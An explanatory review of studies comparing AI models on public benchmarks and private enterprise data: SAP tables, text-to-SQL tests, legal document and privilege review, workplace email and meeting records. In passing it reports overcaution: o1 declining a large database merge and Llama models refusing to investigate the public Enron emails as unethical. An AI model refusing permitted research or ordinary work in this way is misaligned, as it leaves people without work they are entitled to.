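In column type annotation, the model reads part of a table and labels each column by what it holds, usually choosing from a list. Companies need these labels when they merge two databases or try to find out what an old one contains. The task is easy when a column headed "Country" contains "France" and "Peru". In SAP's software, which many large firms use for accounts, orders and stock, a country column is headed LAND1 and contains codes such as "NZ".

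In text-to-SQL, the model turns a question such as "Which French customers have unpaid invoices?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases.

Public tests of both tasks take their tables from places such as Wikipedia, GitHub and government websites.

### SAP's customer tables

In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) tested models on an SAP customer's real tables, which researchers rarely get to use. SAP experts helped them pick 100 of the most widely used tables from several thousand. The researchers compared these with public datasets such as SportsTables, which contains sports statistics.

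| | SportsTables | SAP customer tables |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | 1,183 | 100 |
| Columns in the median table | 21 | 46 |
| Rows in the median table | 32 | 473,038 |
| Empty cells | 7% | 43% |
| Column types | 452 | 5,089 |

Each model received three random rows of a table, the column names, a list of possible labels and one worked example. The researchers scored the answers by F1, averaged so that common labels count for more.

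| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SportsTables | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SAP tables, 200 column types | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SAP tables, all 5,089 column types | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Columns that the customer had added | 0.03 | 0.15 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than these two models in every row.

The first drop is the largest, but the public test was easier because the models could see the column names, which usually supply the labels in public benchmarks. Researchers normally hide the names for this reason. On GitTables, another public set, GPT-4o scored 0.99 with the names and 0.56 without. With the names hidden, it scored 0.57 on SportsTables and 0.04 on SAP's tables. Hiding the names may make the SAP test too hard, however, because a column of codes such as "Z01" may mean nothing even to an expert who can't see its heading. The paper gives no score for SAP experts on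 the same task, so it is unclear how well anyone could do.

The last row of the table best isolates the effect of missing knowledge. SAP publishes documentation for its standard tables, so a model may have learned what KUNNR means (the customer number). But customers also add their own columns, and often nobody documents these even inside the company. Both models scored 7 points lower on the added columns than on the full set of types. This drop is smaller than the first one, but scores were already too low to fall much further. If the researchers had introduced the added columns first, the drop might have looked much larger.

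### Width, empty cells and column names

Bodensohn and colleagues also varied table properties one at a time. The models scored clearly lower on wider tables. When a table had many columns, they sometimes returned the wrong number of labels.

In this experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.27 when it labeled all the columns of an SAP table at once and 0.52 when it labeled one column at a time with the full table still in the prompt. On SportsTables the same change made almost no difference (0.91 to 0.89), so the gap between the two datasets fell from 0.64 to 0.37. GPT-4o had evidently learned enough to label many of the columns it first got wrong. Labeling one column at a time raised the cost of one pass through the 100 tables from $4.37 to $53.85.

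The tables had many empty cells, but these had little effect when the models could see the column names. Scores barely changed as the researchers deleted more of the data, even when none was left, because the models labeled the columns almost entirely from their names. Empty cells lowered the scores only when the names were missing, and those scores were already close to zero.

SAP's tables also take about twice as many tokens per byte as Wikipedia (0.47 against 0.23), because tokenizers split codes and long numbers into many pieces. At February 2025 prices, having GPT-4o-mini read the customer's whole database once would have cost about $463,000.

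### Matching payments to invoices

A second experiment shows how far scores can fall because of the task alone. Bodensohn and colleagues built an artificial set of customer payments and invoices that imitates real company data, and asked models whether a given payment belonged to a given invoice. They started with clean data and then added complications one at a time.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
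|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, one payment per invoice | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Typing errors and small discrepancies | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| One payment for several invoices, or the reverse | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Each invoice spread over several tables | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

All four models were almost perfect on the clean version, so they could recognize payments and invoices and match them. Their scores later dropped because of complications that would also make the job harder for a person. Most of their mistakes were missed matches, and they rarely paired a payment with the wrong invoice.

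GPT-4o still scored 0.97 when the amount was up to ten cents too low, but only 0.57 with small changes to the customer's name, such as "KL Technologies" for "Kim & Lee Technologies". An accounts clerk would probably accept the shorter name if the amount and invoice number matched.

Performance also fell as the databases grew. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 merged two customer databases, 64% of the cells were correct with 50 customers in total and 13% with 200. With 300 customers, the model declined to do the task.

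### When documentation does not help

If a model lacks knowledge that a company has written down, the obvious remedy is to put the document in the prompt. Bodensohn and colleagues tried this with SIGNAL, a language SAP's customers use to query data about their business processes. SIGNAL resembles SQL, and its documentation is public, but far fewer people use it or discuss it online than SQL, so training data contains only a small amount of it.

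The models had to translate 200 requests into SIGNAL. These are the shares of queries that returned the right result:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Three example queries added | 18% | 27% | 23% | 29% |
| Documentation added as well | 10% | 20% | 11% | 35% |

Three examples helped every model, but adding the documentation to those examples made three of the four models worse. The models often confused column names from the documentation's examples with those in the request.

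The models also kept writing SQL instead of SIGNAL. With the documentation in its prompt, GPT-4o made 75 syntax errors, even though the prompt included explicit rules against such mistakes. In 50 of them, it grouped results by column name, which SQL allows, but SIGNAL requires a column number. The researchers suspect that the large amount of SQL in the training data causes this bias. If so, having so much of a similar public language in the training data hurt performance as much as having so little SIGNAL.

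All the models in the SAP study date from 2024, and no reruns with newer models appear to have been published. Bodensohn and colleagues expected the exact figures to change. Wu and Xiao's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that recent models follow unusual definitions much more reliably, so the SIGNAL scores in particular are probably out of date. The low scores on columns the customer added are more likely to persist.

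### Goby: public data with private labels

*Mind the Data Gap*, an earlier study of column type annotation by Kayali, Wenz and colleagues, found a much smaller gap. It used data from an event promotion company whose developers had written over a thousand small programs to collect event listings from web pages and APIs. The resulting benchmark, Goby, has 1,187 tables with about 4 million rows. The company's staff had labeled 40% of the columns using their own scheme.

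A language model scored an F1 of 0.71 on Goby, compared with 0.89 on VizNet, a public benchmark. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were already old when the study appeared.

Unfamiliar data can't easily explain this gap, because event listings are written for the public and many of Goby's came straight from the web. But the labels were private, and the scheme had separate ones for a venue link, a website, a "more info" address and a "call to action" address, which are all web addresses. A model given a column of web addresses can't tell which label the company would have chosen.

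Kayali and colleagues then had a model arrange the labels in a tree, with headings such as location and contact details, and put the whole tree in the prompt. The score rose to 0.85. Showing the model one level of the tree at a time raised it only to 0.76, and forcing the output to follow the tree lowered it to 0.66. The full tree probably worked best because the model could compare all the options before choosing.

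The researchers conclude that this raises performance on company data to the level seen on public data, but part of the gain may come from easier scoring. Their tree merged several of the company's labels, including the four kinds of web address, into one. They also accepted some close answers, such as a neighbouring label under the same heading. A company that needed its original distinctions would see less improvement.

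Most of the gap disappeared without further training on company data, once the prompt explained the label scheme and the scoring allowed for near misses. The model had mainly lacked information about how one company categorized its data, which it could not have learned from other companies' tables.

Contamination could also have inflated the public score. Kayali and colleagues think this is unlikely, because an earlier study tested models on tables that came from the same kinds of public source but were published after the models were trained, and scores hardly changed.

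### Turning questions into queries

Text-to-SQL has more recent results. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[R(\hat{Y}_i) = R(Y_i)\right],$$

where $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's query for question $i$, $Y_i$ is the reference query, and $R$ gives the result of running a query. The term in brackets counts as 1 if the results match and 0 otherwise. A query that is right except for one missing condition therefore scores zero.

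By 2024, systems built on GPT-4 had reached 91.2% on Spider 1.0 and 73.0% on BIRD, the standard public benchmarks. Because these benchmarks have small databases and simple questions, *Spider 2.0* introduced 632 harder problems on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of them.

Scores have since risen sharply. On XLANG Lab's leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, the top system scores 90.31% and the next three score between 82% and 87%. These are specialised systems from companies rather than plain models, and the question set is not quite the same as the one o1-preview was tested on. Even so, AI systems can now handle databases of the size that companies use when the contents are public and well documented.

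The top scores need some caution because many of the reference answers are wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found annotation errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8% of BIRD. Correcting BIRD moved systems by up to nine places in the rankings. If the Spider 2.0-Snow error rate applies to all 547 questions, only 37.2% are free of errors, and a system that scores 90% must get at least 52.8 percentage points from flawed questions. Some of the errors may be harmless, but the leading systems may have adapted to the benchmark's mistakes.

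### BEAVER

Results on private databases are far lower than on public ones. For *BEAVER*, Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) collected 812 tables from three private data warehouses, which are large databases that an organisation uses for analysis. One belongs to a university's IT department, another to a research laboratory that runs a computing cluster, and the third to a residential building. None belongs to a large commercial firm, but like such firms' databases, they have obscure names and unrecorded links between tables.

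For example, one question asks for rooms in "the Stata building", but the table of rooms identifies buildings only by number. A model has to find a different table, work out that "the Stata building" means the Ray and Maria Stata Center, and use that building's number, 32. The full query is more than 100 lines long.

In the latest version of the paper, the best system answers 11.4% of the questions correctly. It combines Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReFoRCE, software that explores the columns, drafts several queries and takes a majority vote. ReFoRCE with GPT-5.2 scores 10.8%. Chen and colleagues report that ReFoRCE scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0.

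This gap of about 50 points does not isolate the effect of privacy, because BEAVER's queries are also much more complex. They average 317 tokens, compared with 145 in Spider 2.0 and 37 in BIRD, and BEAVER's databases have about twice as many tables as Spider 2.0's.

BEAVER's design allows a partial separation of the two causes. The organisations released only a month of query logs, which yielded 254 usable queries. The researchers broke these down into templates, had GPT-5.2 recombine them into 8,874 new queries, and had experts check each one. Some of the new queries need private facts, such as a building's number, some have a complicated structure, and some have both. These are ReFoRCE's average scores over seven models:

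| Type of query | Correct |
|---|---|
| Simple, needs private facts | 32.0% |
| Complex, needs no private facts | 7.2% |
| Complex, needs private facts | 5.4% |
| Real queries from the logs | 8.2% |

Among complex queries, accuracy falls from 7.2% to 5.4% when they need private facts, an odds ratio of about 1.4. Among queries that need private facts, accuracy falls from 32.0% on simple queries to 5.4% on complex ones, an odds ratio of about 8. Complexity is therefore a much greater obstacle than the need for private facts. The benchmark leaves out simple queries that need no private facts, so it can't show how much needing them lowers accuracy on simple queries.

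Private knowledge also affects queries that supposedly need none, because every query uses the warehouse's own table and column names. When Chen and colleagues told the models which tables and columns to use and how to link them, average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.9%. Further hints, including the private facts, raised it to 25.9%. Even with every hint, GPT-5.2 got only 30.1% of these queries right. In a sample of 275 wrong queries that models wrote with hints, almost half had structural errors, such as grouping the data at the wrong level.

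Other organisations can build a similar test from their own query logs. A log contains the queries that staff ran but not the questions they were trying to answer, and writing those questions by hand takes experts a long time. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that speeds this up. The tool splits a complicated query into parts, looks up similar queries that people have already described, and has a language model draft four possible questions. An expert then picks one, edits it or ranks the drafts. The expert is needed for terms such as "J-term", which at MIT means a one-month term in January.

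Wenz and colleagues also compared one of BEAVER's warehouses with public benchmarks. About 15% of the values in the warehouse's columns are missing, compared with almost none in the public benchmarks. But public queries are not always simpler, as those in the FIBEN benchmark are on average 62% longer than the warehouse's.

### EntSQL

BEAVER's hints are short and specific, but an employee is more likely to have a policy document that contains the right rule somewhere in it. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this situation with 1,066 questions based on one company's real query logs. The questions cover finance, treasury, staff, business management and the company's union and party organisations. For 96% of them, the answer depends on knowledge that is in neither the question nor the database, such as how the company defines revenue or when its financial year starts.

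The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested one agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run its queries and correct them. Experts answered a sample of 212 questions.

| Material supplied with the question and database structure | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
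| Nothing more | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| The company document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Only the relevant rules | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Claude Code had the best average in all three conditions. The documents are only a few pages long, averaging 3,600 to 5,300 tokens depending on the subject area, so every model could read them in full. Even with the documents, the best system answered fewer than one question in six correctly.

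Given the relevant rules, experts answered 84% of the questions correctly, while Claude Code answered 20%. Missing facts therefore explain most of the errors experts made without the rules, but only a small part of Claude Code's. In Wu and Xiao's multiple-choice tests, by contrast, providing definitions corrected most of DeepSeek's errors. Choosing an answer may require applying only one rule, whereas an EntSQL query averages 389 tokens and fails if any part is wrong.

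Liao and colleagues classified 982 wrong queries that Qwen 3.6 Max wrote. In 54.6% of them, the main error was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or the wrong code for a category. Another 14.4% covered the wrong period, department or other range of data. The model could usually write valid SQL but didn't turn the company's rules into the right conditions.

Finance questions lower the average considerably. There are 351 of them, and the eight systems averaged close to zero on them even with the relevant rules. Without them, Claude Code's score would rise from 15.9% to about 24%. The finance questions seem answerable. The experts scored 84% overall, so if finance made up a third of their sample too, they must have solved at least about half of the finance questions. But the experts may have known company habits that the written rules left out, which would make the comparison unfair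 to the models.

The questions were originally in Chinese. Translation doesn't seem to have caused the low scores, since results in the two languages differed by less than one point in the two subject areas the researchers compared.

Definitions help more when the queries are simpler. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) cites a test with 100 questions about a retail database, in which a 4-kilobyte document of business definitions raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by 17 to 23 points. With the document, the three models were about equally accurate.

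BEAVER and EntSQL have no published results for the leading models of late 2026, but the rise in Spider 2.0's scores suggests that newer systems would do better on both. The latest evidence from a real project comes from *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), which tested 15 models on a text-to-SQL system that engineers had already built for a customer. The researchers withheld the customer's requirements, and the strongest models recovered more than 80% of them, but only 25% of the models' attempts to deliver a working system met all three acceptance criteria. This was a single project, so results for other customers might be better or worse. Work at this scale is also hard when no real company's secrets are involved. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which simulates a food delivery company, the best of 14 models solved 34.8% of the tasks.

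### Models built for tables

Companies also use tables to make predictions, such as whether a delivery will be late. They often do this with tabular models, which learn to predict one column from the others and, unlike chatbots, do not write text. In *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) compared seven such methods on 557 prediction tasks from inside SAP and 260 public ones.

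The models ranked considerably differently on SAP's tasks than on public tables. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, two of the strongest models on public tables, did worse on SAP's tasks than an untuned random forest, a much older method. ConTextTab, which SAP developed, was slightly behind on public tables but did well on SAP's. A firm that chose its model from a public leaderboard could easily pick the wrong one.

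Kim and colleagues link this to differences in the data. Public tables consist mostly of numbers, while SAP's tables contain many names, categories and codes. ConTextTab can process words directly. The company tables also had more repeated values, more possible outcomes, and larger changes between the training and test data.

SAP's researchers tested the company's own model on its own data, and nobody outside SAP can check the tasks. They also used each model's default data preparation, which may have put models designed for numbers at a disadvantage.

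TabPFN-2.5 was trained on artificial tables, so a lack of confidential records in a web corpus can't explain its poor results. ConTextTab was trained on a public collection of real tables and still did well on SAP's tasks. Its success more likely comes from its ability to handle text than from access to private records.

Better design can't supply every missing fact. Kim and colleagues give the example of material number 1000023, which might be a turbine at one company and a cardboard box at another. Training on the first company's records would teach a model the wrong meaning for the second.

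## Legal letters, contracts and workplace email

Courts publish judgments, governments publish statutes, and listed companies file their important contracts with regulators. Letters of advice, settlement offers, negotiation drafts and emails between lawyers and clients stay private. For a single deal, the signed contract may be online while the drafts and the emails in which lawyers argued over each clause remain in the firms' files.

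*The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025) contains about 1.04 million public contracts, which companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2000 and early 2023. But *CUAD* (2021), a contract review dataset built from the same filings, describes these contracts as more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general.

### Which half the benchmarks use

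The main legal benchmarks use public documents. *LegalBench* (2023) has 162 tasks, and *Thomson* (2026) lists its largest task families. CUAD supplies 38 tasks and MAUD, a set of merger agreements from SEC filings, supplies 34, together 44% of the benchmark. Other tasks use privacy policies, companies' statements about their supply chains, and court decisions. None of the largest families uses lawyers' letters or client files.

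Models do well even on public contracts they can't have trained on. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause in each of 119 filed contracts and had six models choose the missing text. The models were right 87% of the time, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. Companies filed 112 of the contracts after August 2025, when the training data of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended. New contracts reuse a lot of old wording, so the models had still trained on a lot of similar text. No one appears to have published a version of this test on private drafts.

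*BERT Goes to Law School* (Elwany and Moore, 2019) is an early study of the effect of training on private contracts. It compared BERT, a small language model from 2018, with copies that the researchers had trained further on a large collection of agreements. Elwany and Moore, whose employer, Lexion, had such a collection, concluded that access to one is a competitive advantage.

### Finding documents for a lawsuit

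Most published measurements on private legal material come from document review. In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents, and those that fall within the request are called "responsive". Large cases involve millions of files, so companies pay teams of contract lawyers to read them. Reviewers are usually measured by recall, the share of responsive documents they find, and precision, the share of the documents they select that are responsive.

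In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 during a live lawsuit. Most of them worked for Relativity, which sells review software. They gave the model the written instructions that senior lawyers had prepared for the human team. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's later product aiR for Review on documents from a client's past case. The law firm Redgrave tested aiR on files from the drug maker Mallinckrodt, which are now in a public archive about the opioid industry. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed Redgrave's test.

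| Documents | Access | Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133,638 from a live lawsuit | Private | GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| Same | Private | GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |
| Same | Private | Contract lawyers | 55% | 91% |
| 1,600 from a past case | Private | aiR | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| 45,004 from the opioid archive | Public | aiR | 87.7% | 28.6% |
| Same | Public | Contract lawyers with older software | 64.4% | 39.2% |

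The figures for the past case are from the published article. An earlier draft of its introduction gave 89% and 85%.

At first sight the models did better on private documents, since precision was at least twice as high there. But precision depends heavily on how many documents are responsive to begin with. If $\pi$ is that share, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of non-responsive documents that the reviewer wrongly selects, then

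$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

About 45% of the documents in the live lawsuit were responsive, against 7.3% in the public opioid sample. Solving for $f$ shows that GPT-4 wrongly selected about 52% of the non-responsive documents in the lawsuit, while aiR wrongly selected about 17% in the public sample, so the result was better on the public documents by this measure. The tools, cases and instructions also differed, so we can't tell from either comparison whether private documents are harder for a model.

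The reference answers are also uncertain. In the live lawsuit, senior lawyers decided which documents were responsive after seeing both GPT-4's output and the contract lawyers' decisions, and they coded only 547 documents. The estimate that the contract lawyers missed some 24,000 responsive documents rests mostly on 38 documents in a sample of 90, all of which GPT-4 had selected. If GPT-4's explanations swayed the senior lawyers on even a few of these, the contract lawyers' recall would appear lower than it was.

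The Redgrave test gives some idea of how likely that is. One expert coded 1,000 documents without seeing the model's answers and found 73 responsive. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, Redgrave then showed the expert aiR's reasoning on 151 close calls. The expert changed ten to responsive and six more to "borderline". Nobody checked whether the reasoning was correct or only persuasive. The contract lawyers disagreed with the expert far more often. They agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called responsive. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which professional reviewers' agreement on this measure ranged from 16% to 35%.

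Cormack and Grossman also dispute that aiR beat the older software. Redgrave counted every document that aiR selected, but counted the older system's selections only if the contract lawyers had also approved them. When the lawyers' approval was required for both systems, recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for the older system. When it was required for neither, recall was 88% for aiR and 97.2% for the older system, though selecting that many documents with the older system would probably cost too much in practice.

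A simpler program, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, did about as well as aiR. Cormack and Grossman developed its method, so they have an interest in the result. The program has no pretraining corpus and learns from the case itself which words go with responsive documents. A task that such a program can do about as well as a language model is a poor test of what the model has learned from public text.

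Outsiders can check little of this work. Omrani and colleagues can't share the lawsuit's documents. Redgrave's documents are public and the firm gave Cormack and Grossman its case-study data, but its prompts remain confidential. The opioid litigation had wide press coverage, so a model's training data may include more about it than about an ordinary dispute. Everlaw's *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* reports that its tool outperformed human reviewers on 7,737 documents from active cases, but Everlaw sells the tool it tested.

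### Privilege review

Lawyers remove privileged documents from the responsive set before handing it over. Omrani and colleagues did not test privilege review, and few published results cover it.

The most detailed results are from before the current generation of models. Zhao, Ye and Yang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review*, used three confidential case files, which together held more than a million documents that lawyers had already labelled. They trained BERT and two simpler programs on each file, then tested them on all three. These are the best F1 scores:

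| Test file | Trained on the same file | Trained on another file |
|---|---|---|
| A (telecoms) | 82% | 47% |
| B (telecoms) | 30% | 22% |
| C (healthcare) | 78% | 5% |

All three files are private legal documents with nearly the same definition of privilege, so unfamiliarity with the genre can't explain the drop. The programs had probably learned details specific to one case, such as the names of its lawyers. Part of the drop comes from the cutoff the programs used to classify a document as privileged. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the cutoff so that each program found 75% of the privileged documents, the best program trained on another case had a precision of 65% on file A, compared with 88% for one trained on A. On file C, the gap was still wide, at 29% compared with 82%.

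A current language model still needs these local facts, though it doesn't need thousands of labelled examples. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes using a Relativity tool on roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. A lawyer at the firm spent nearly two weeks telling the tool which side each law firm, lawyer and outside company was on. An email to a client's own lawyer is usually privileged, while the same email to the opponent's lawyer is not, and the text may not show whose lawyer received it. The firm estimates that the tool cut costs by about 75% compared with having people read everything, but it doesn't report recall or precision, so readers can't weigh the saving against the number of privileged documents the tool missed.

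### Tests built from law firms' work

Several newer tests compare AI products with lawyers on tasks that law firms supplied. The testing company Vals AI published the first in February 2025. According to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), eight firms provided more than 500 samples covering seven kinds of task. The lawyers in the comparison group thought they were doing ordinary client work. The AI products did better at summarising and at answering questions about documents, where the best product scored 94.8%. The lawyers did better at research in SEC filings (70.1% against 55.2%) and at redlining (marking changes to a draft contract).

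The samples came from law firms but probably contained little confidential information. Before the study, LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study* reported that firms would supply "non-confidential or publicly sourced" documents. The published results are also incomplete because vendors can withdraw. LexisNexis withdrew from most of the tasks after Vals AI had written the report.

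A second Vals AI study, *VLAIR*, tested legal research with 200 questions from law firms. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers scored 69%. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised legal products, at 80%, but worse at citing good sources. The answers are in statutes and judgments, so the study tests work with public legal text. The leading vendors did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

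Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has built two benchmarks. The older one, BigLaw Bench, uses publicly available documents. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that scores on it rose from about 60% in 2024 to 90% with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the newer one, which has 1,250 tasks. Its designers started from real client matters and broke them into assignments that a junior lawyer might get. But the company and the deal in the published example are fictional, and Harvey produced tasks in bulk with a system that generates documents and scenarios. Anyone can download the tasks and check the marking, but judging how closely the invented documents resemble the original client files would require access to those files.

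Scores on the two Harvey benchmarks can't be compared, because the newer one gives no partial credit. Its tasks have about 60 criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to complete a task. A model with a 98% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently of the others, would complete the task $0.98^{57} \approx 32\%$ of the time.

Benchmarks for negotiation drafts have begun to appear. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) lists two. RedlineBench, from June 2026, scores models on software contracts negotiated over several rounds. ContractBench, from October, compares models' edits on 350 contract-review tasks with those of five lawyers. Neither compares public contracts with private ones.

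### Enron and Avocado

For two decades, research on workplace email has depended on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. *Scout* (2025) attributes the release of the emails to an investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, while *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) attributes it to the bankruptcy proceedings. The employees never consented to the release. According to *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026), the original release held about 1.5 million emails, and researchers later removed some at employees' request. The current version dates from 2015.

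Researchers adopted the Enron email collection because it was real, covered many subjects and had no restrictive licence, and because other companies had no reason to publish their email. *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024) still called it the only corporate email collection open to the public. That paper used a version with 517,431 emails from 151 employees.

These advantages make Enron a poor stand-in for email that a model has never seen. Copies have been online for more than 20 years, and The Pile, an open pretraining corpus from 2020, includes the emails as a separate component. *EnronQA* (Ryan, 2025) offers 528,304 questions about 103,638 of the emails to test systems that search private documents, but a model trained on the emails could answer some of them from memory. The emails are also old. Their writers had no workplace chat or smartphones, so they used email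 for short exchanges that staff would now have elsewhere.

The Avocado collection is newer than the Enron emails and harder to obtain. It holds about 2 million emails, attachments and other items from 279 accounts at a failed information technology company, which researchers call "Avocado" to hide its name. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data for research, supplies the collection under licence, so it is less likely than Enron to be in a web corpus. Researchers can also use it to check whether a result holds at a second company.

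Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019) made the closest comparison of the two companies' emails in *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email*. They trained models to spot promises, such as an offer to send a report by the end of the day. The models were reliable on emails from the company they had trained on and worse on emails from the other company. This shows that companies' emails differ, but it doesn't measure the effect of keeping one collection private, because both were available for training.

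*Entities of Interest* (2021) tested a method for ranking the likely recipients of an email. The method scored higher on the restricted Avocado collection than on Enron, even though its settings had been chosen using Enron. The suggested reason is that Avocado has fewer possible recipients and more emails per person.

There appears to be no controlled comparison of how a current language model performs on the public Enron emails and on unreleased email. A company that buys a private archive, as Google did with Spirit Airlines' emails, could make this comparison using matched messages. It would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers. In *Scout*, for example, Llama models often declined to investigate the Enron emails because they treated the request as unethical or illegal, so the researchers switched to a model that complied.

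### Meeting records

Records of private meetings are even scarcer. One of the main public collections, AMI, consists of staged business meetings. *What's Wrong?* (2024) explains that QMSum, a common test for summaries, combines AMI with academic and parliamentary meetings. A model can therefore do well on QMSum without summarising a real business meeting.

*Policies and Evaluation for Online Meeting Summarization* (2025) rejected AMI as staged and repetitive and instead used AutoMin, which contains real meetings. AutoMin's test set has only 12 meetings, and its creators had replaced names with labels such as "PERSON". Putting random names back improved the summaries, so de-identification can lower a model's score. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025) uses artificial meetings to address the shortage and tests four models on them and on QMSum. No published study appears to compare models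 on public meetings and matched private ones.

### Why there is less evidence than in medicine

A general counsel who testified at a recent hearing on AI in legal services had no comparative legal studies to cite and used data from medicine instead, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

Law has no collection of client files equivalent to MIMIC, whose hospital notes allow one medical research team to rerun another's experiment on the same data. Zhao and colleagues knew of only one public test set for privilege review, from 2010, and it had reliability problems. A hospital can release thousands of de-identified notes under one set of rules, but a law firm would need permission from each client, because the privilege belongs to the client.

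Disclosure can also waive privilege, a risk with no close parallel in medicine. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) calls accidental disclosure "potentially devastating" to a case because it can reveal a client's strategy to the opponent. Researchers often work around the problem. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) tested privilege review on artificial documents. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) deals with a privilege for governments' internal deliberations. It used a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, because officials often can't send unreleased documents to a cloud service.

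Legal work is also hard to score. A prediction that a patient will return to hospital can be checked within 30 days, but when a client settles on a lawyer's advice, nobody finds out what the court would have decided. Two good lawyers may also write different letters on the same facts. This is partly why nearly all the measurements on real case files are of yes-or-no decisions about documents. Cameron notes that the Redgrave test included no summaries or chronologies, although lawyers already use AI to write both in live cases.

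## How synthetic confidential documents are made

A synthetic document is one that a person or a model writes to stand in for a real confidential document. Some of the tests already described used synthetic documents, such as Harvey's invented client files and Bodensohn and colleagues' artificial payments and invoices. Most research on how to make them concerns clinical notes, partly because researchers can imitate the real notes in MIMIC.

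The methods differ mainly in how closely the writer works from real documents. A note about an invented patient can't expose anyone, but it may not look much like a real note. A model trained on thousands of real notes can imitate them much better, but it may also copy parts of them.

### Experts write mock documents

A doctor or lawyer can invent a case and write it up in the usual form, or change a real document so heavily that the case becomes fictitious. *Clinical document corpora*, a survey with a focus on German, found only six publications about synthetic clinical collections. One collection contains 400 surgical reports and 470 case descriptions taken from textbooks for medical students. Its developers couldn't share the texts because the publishers own the copyright, so they distributed code instead.

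Experts who write mock documents can choose which cases to include. For *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, physicians wrote 108 mock scan reports to test whether models could work out how far a cancer had spread. They could cover each stage in balanced numbers, while a hospital's files might contain very few reports for some stages. However, real reports vary much more in style, terminology and detail, according to the paper. Mock documents are also likely to be tidier than real ones.

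A model can also invent cases. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes 70 fictitious patients, each with 20 to 50 notes covering a whole hospital stay. All the notes on a patient have to agree about the same events, which is hard to achieve over a long record. Real records often contradict themselves, so consistent synthetic notes may be easier to work with than real ones.

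### A model rewrites existing text

Another method starts from public text about real patients, such as the anonymised case reports in medical journals. Researchers prompt a model to rewrite a report as a clinical document, such as a discharge summary. The result has a medically plausible story and the headings of a clinical note. *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* similarly turned Reddit posts into notes for training a program to detect low self-esteem. The researchers left a full check against real notes for later.

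Synthetic clinical notes generated from case reports are limited by what those reports contain. Case reports tend to cover unusual patients. They are also tidier than ward notes, so the model has to draw the style of ward notes from whatever notes, or imitations of notes, it was trained on.

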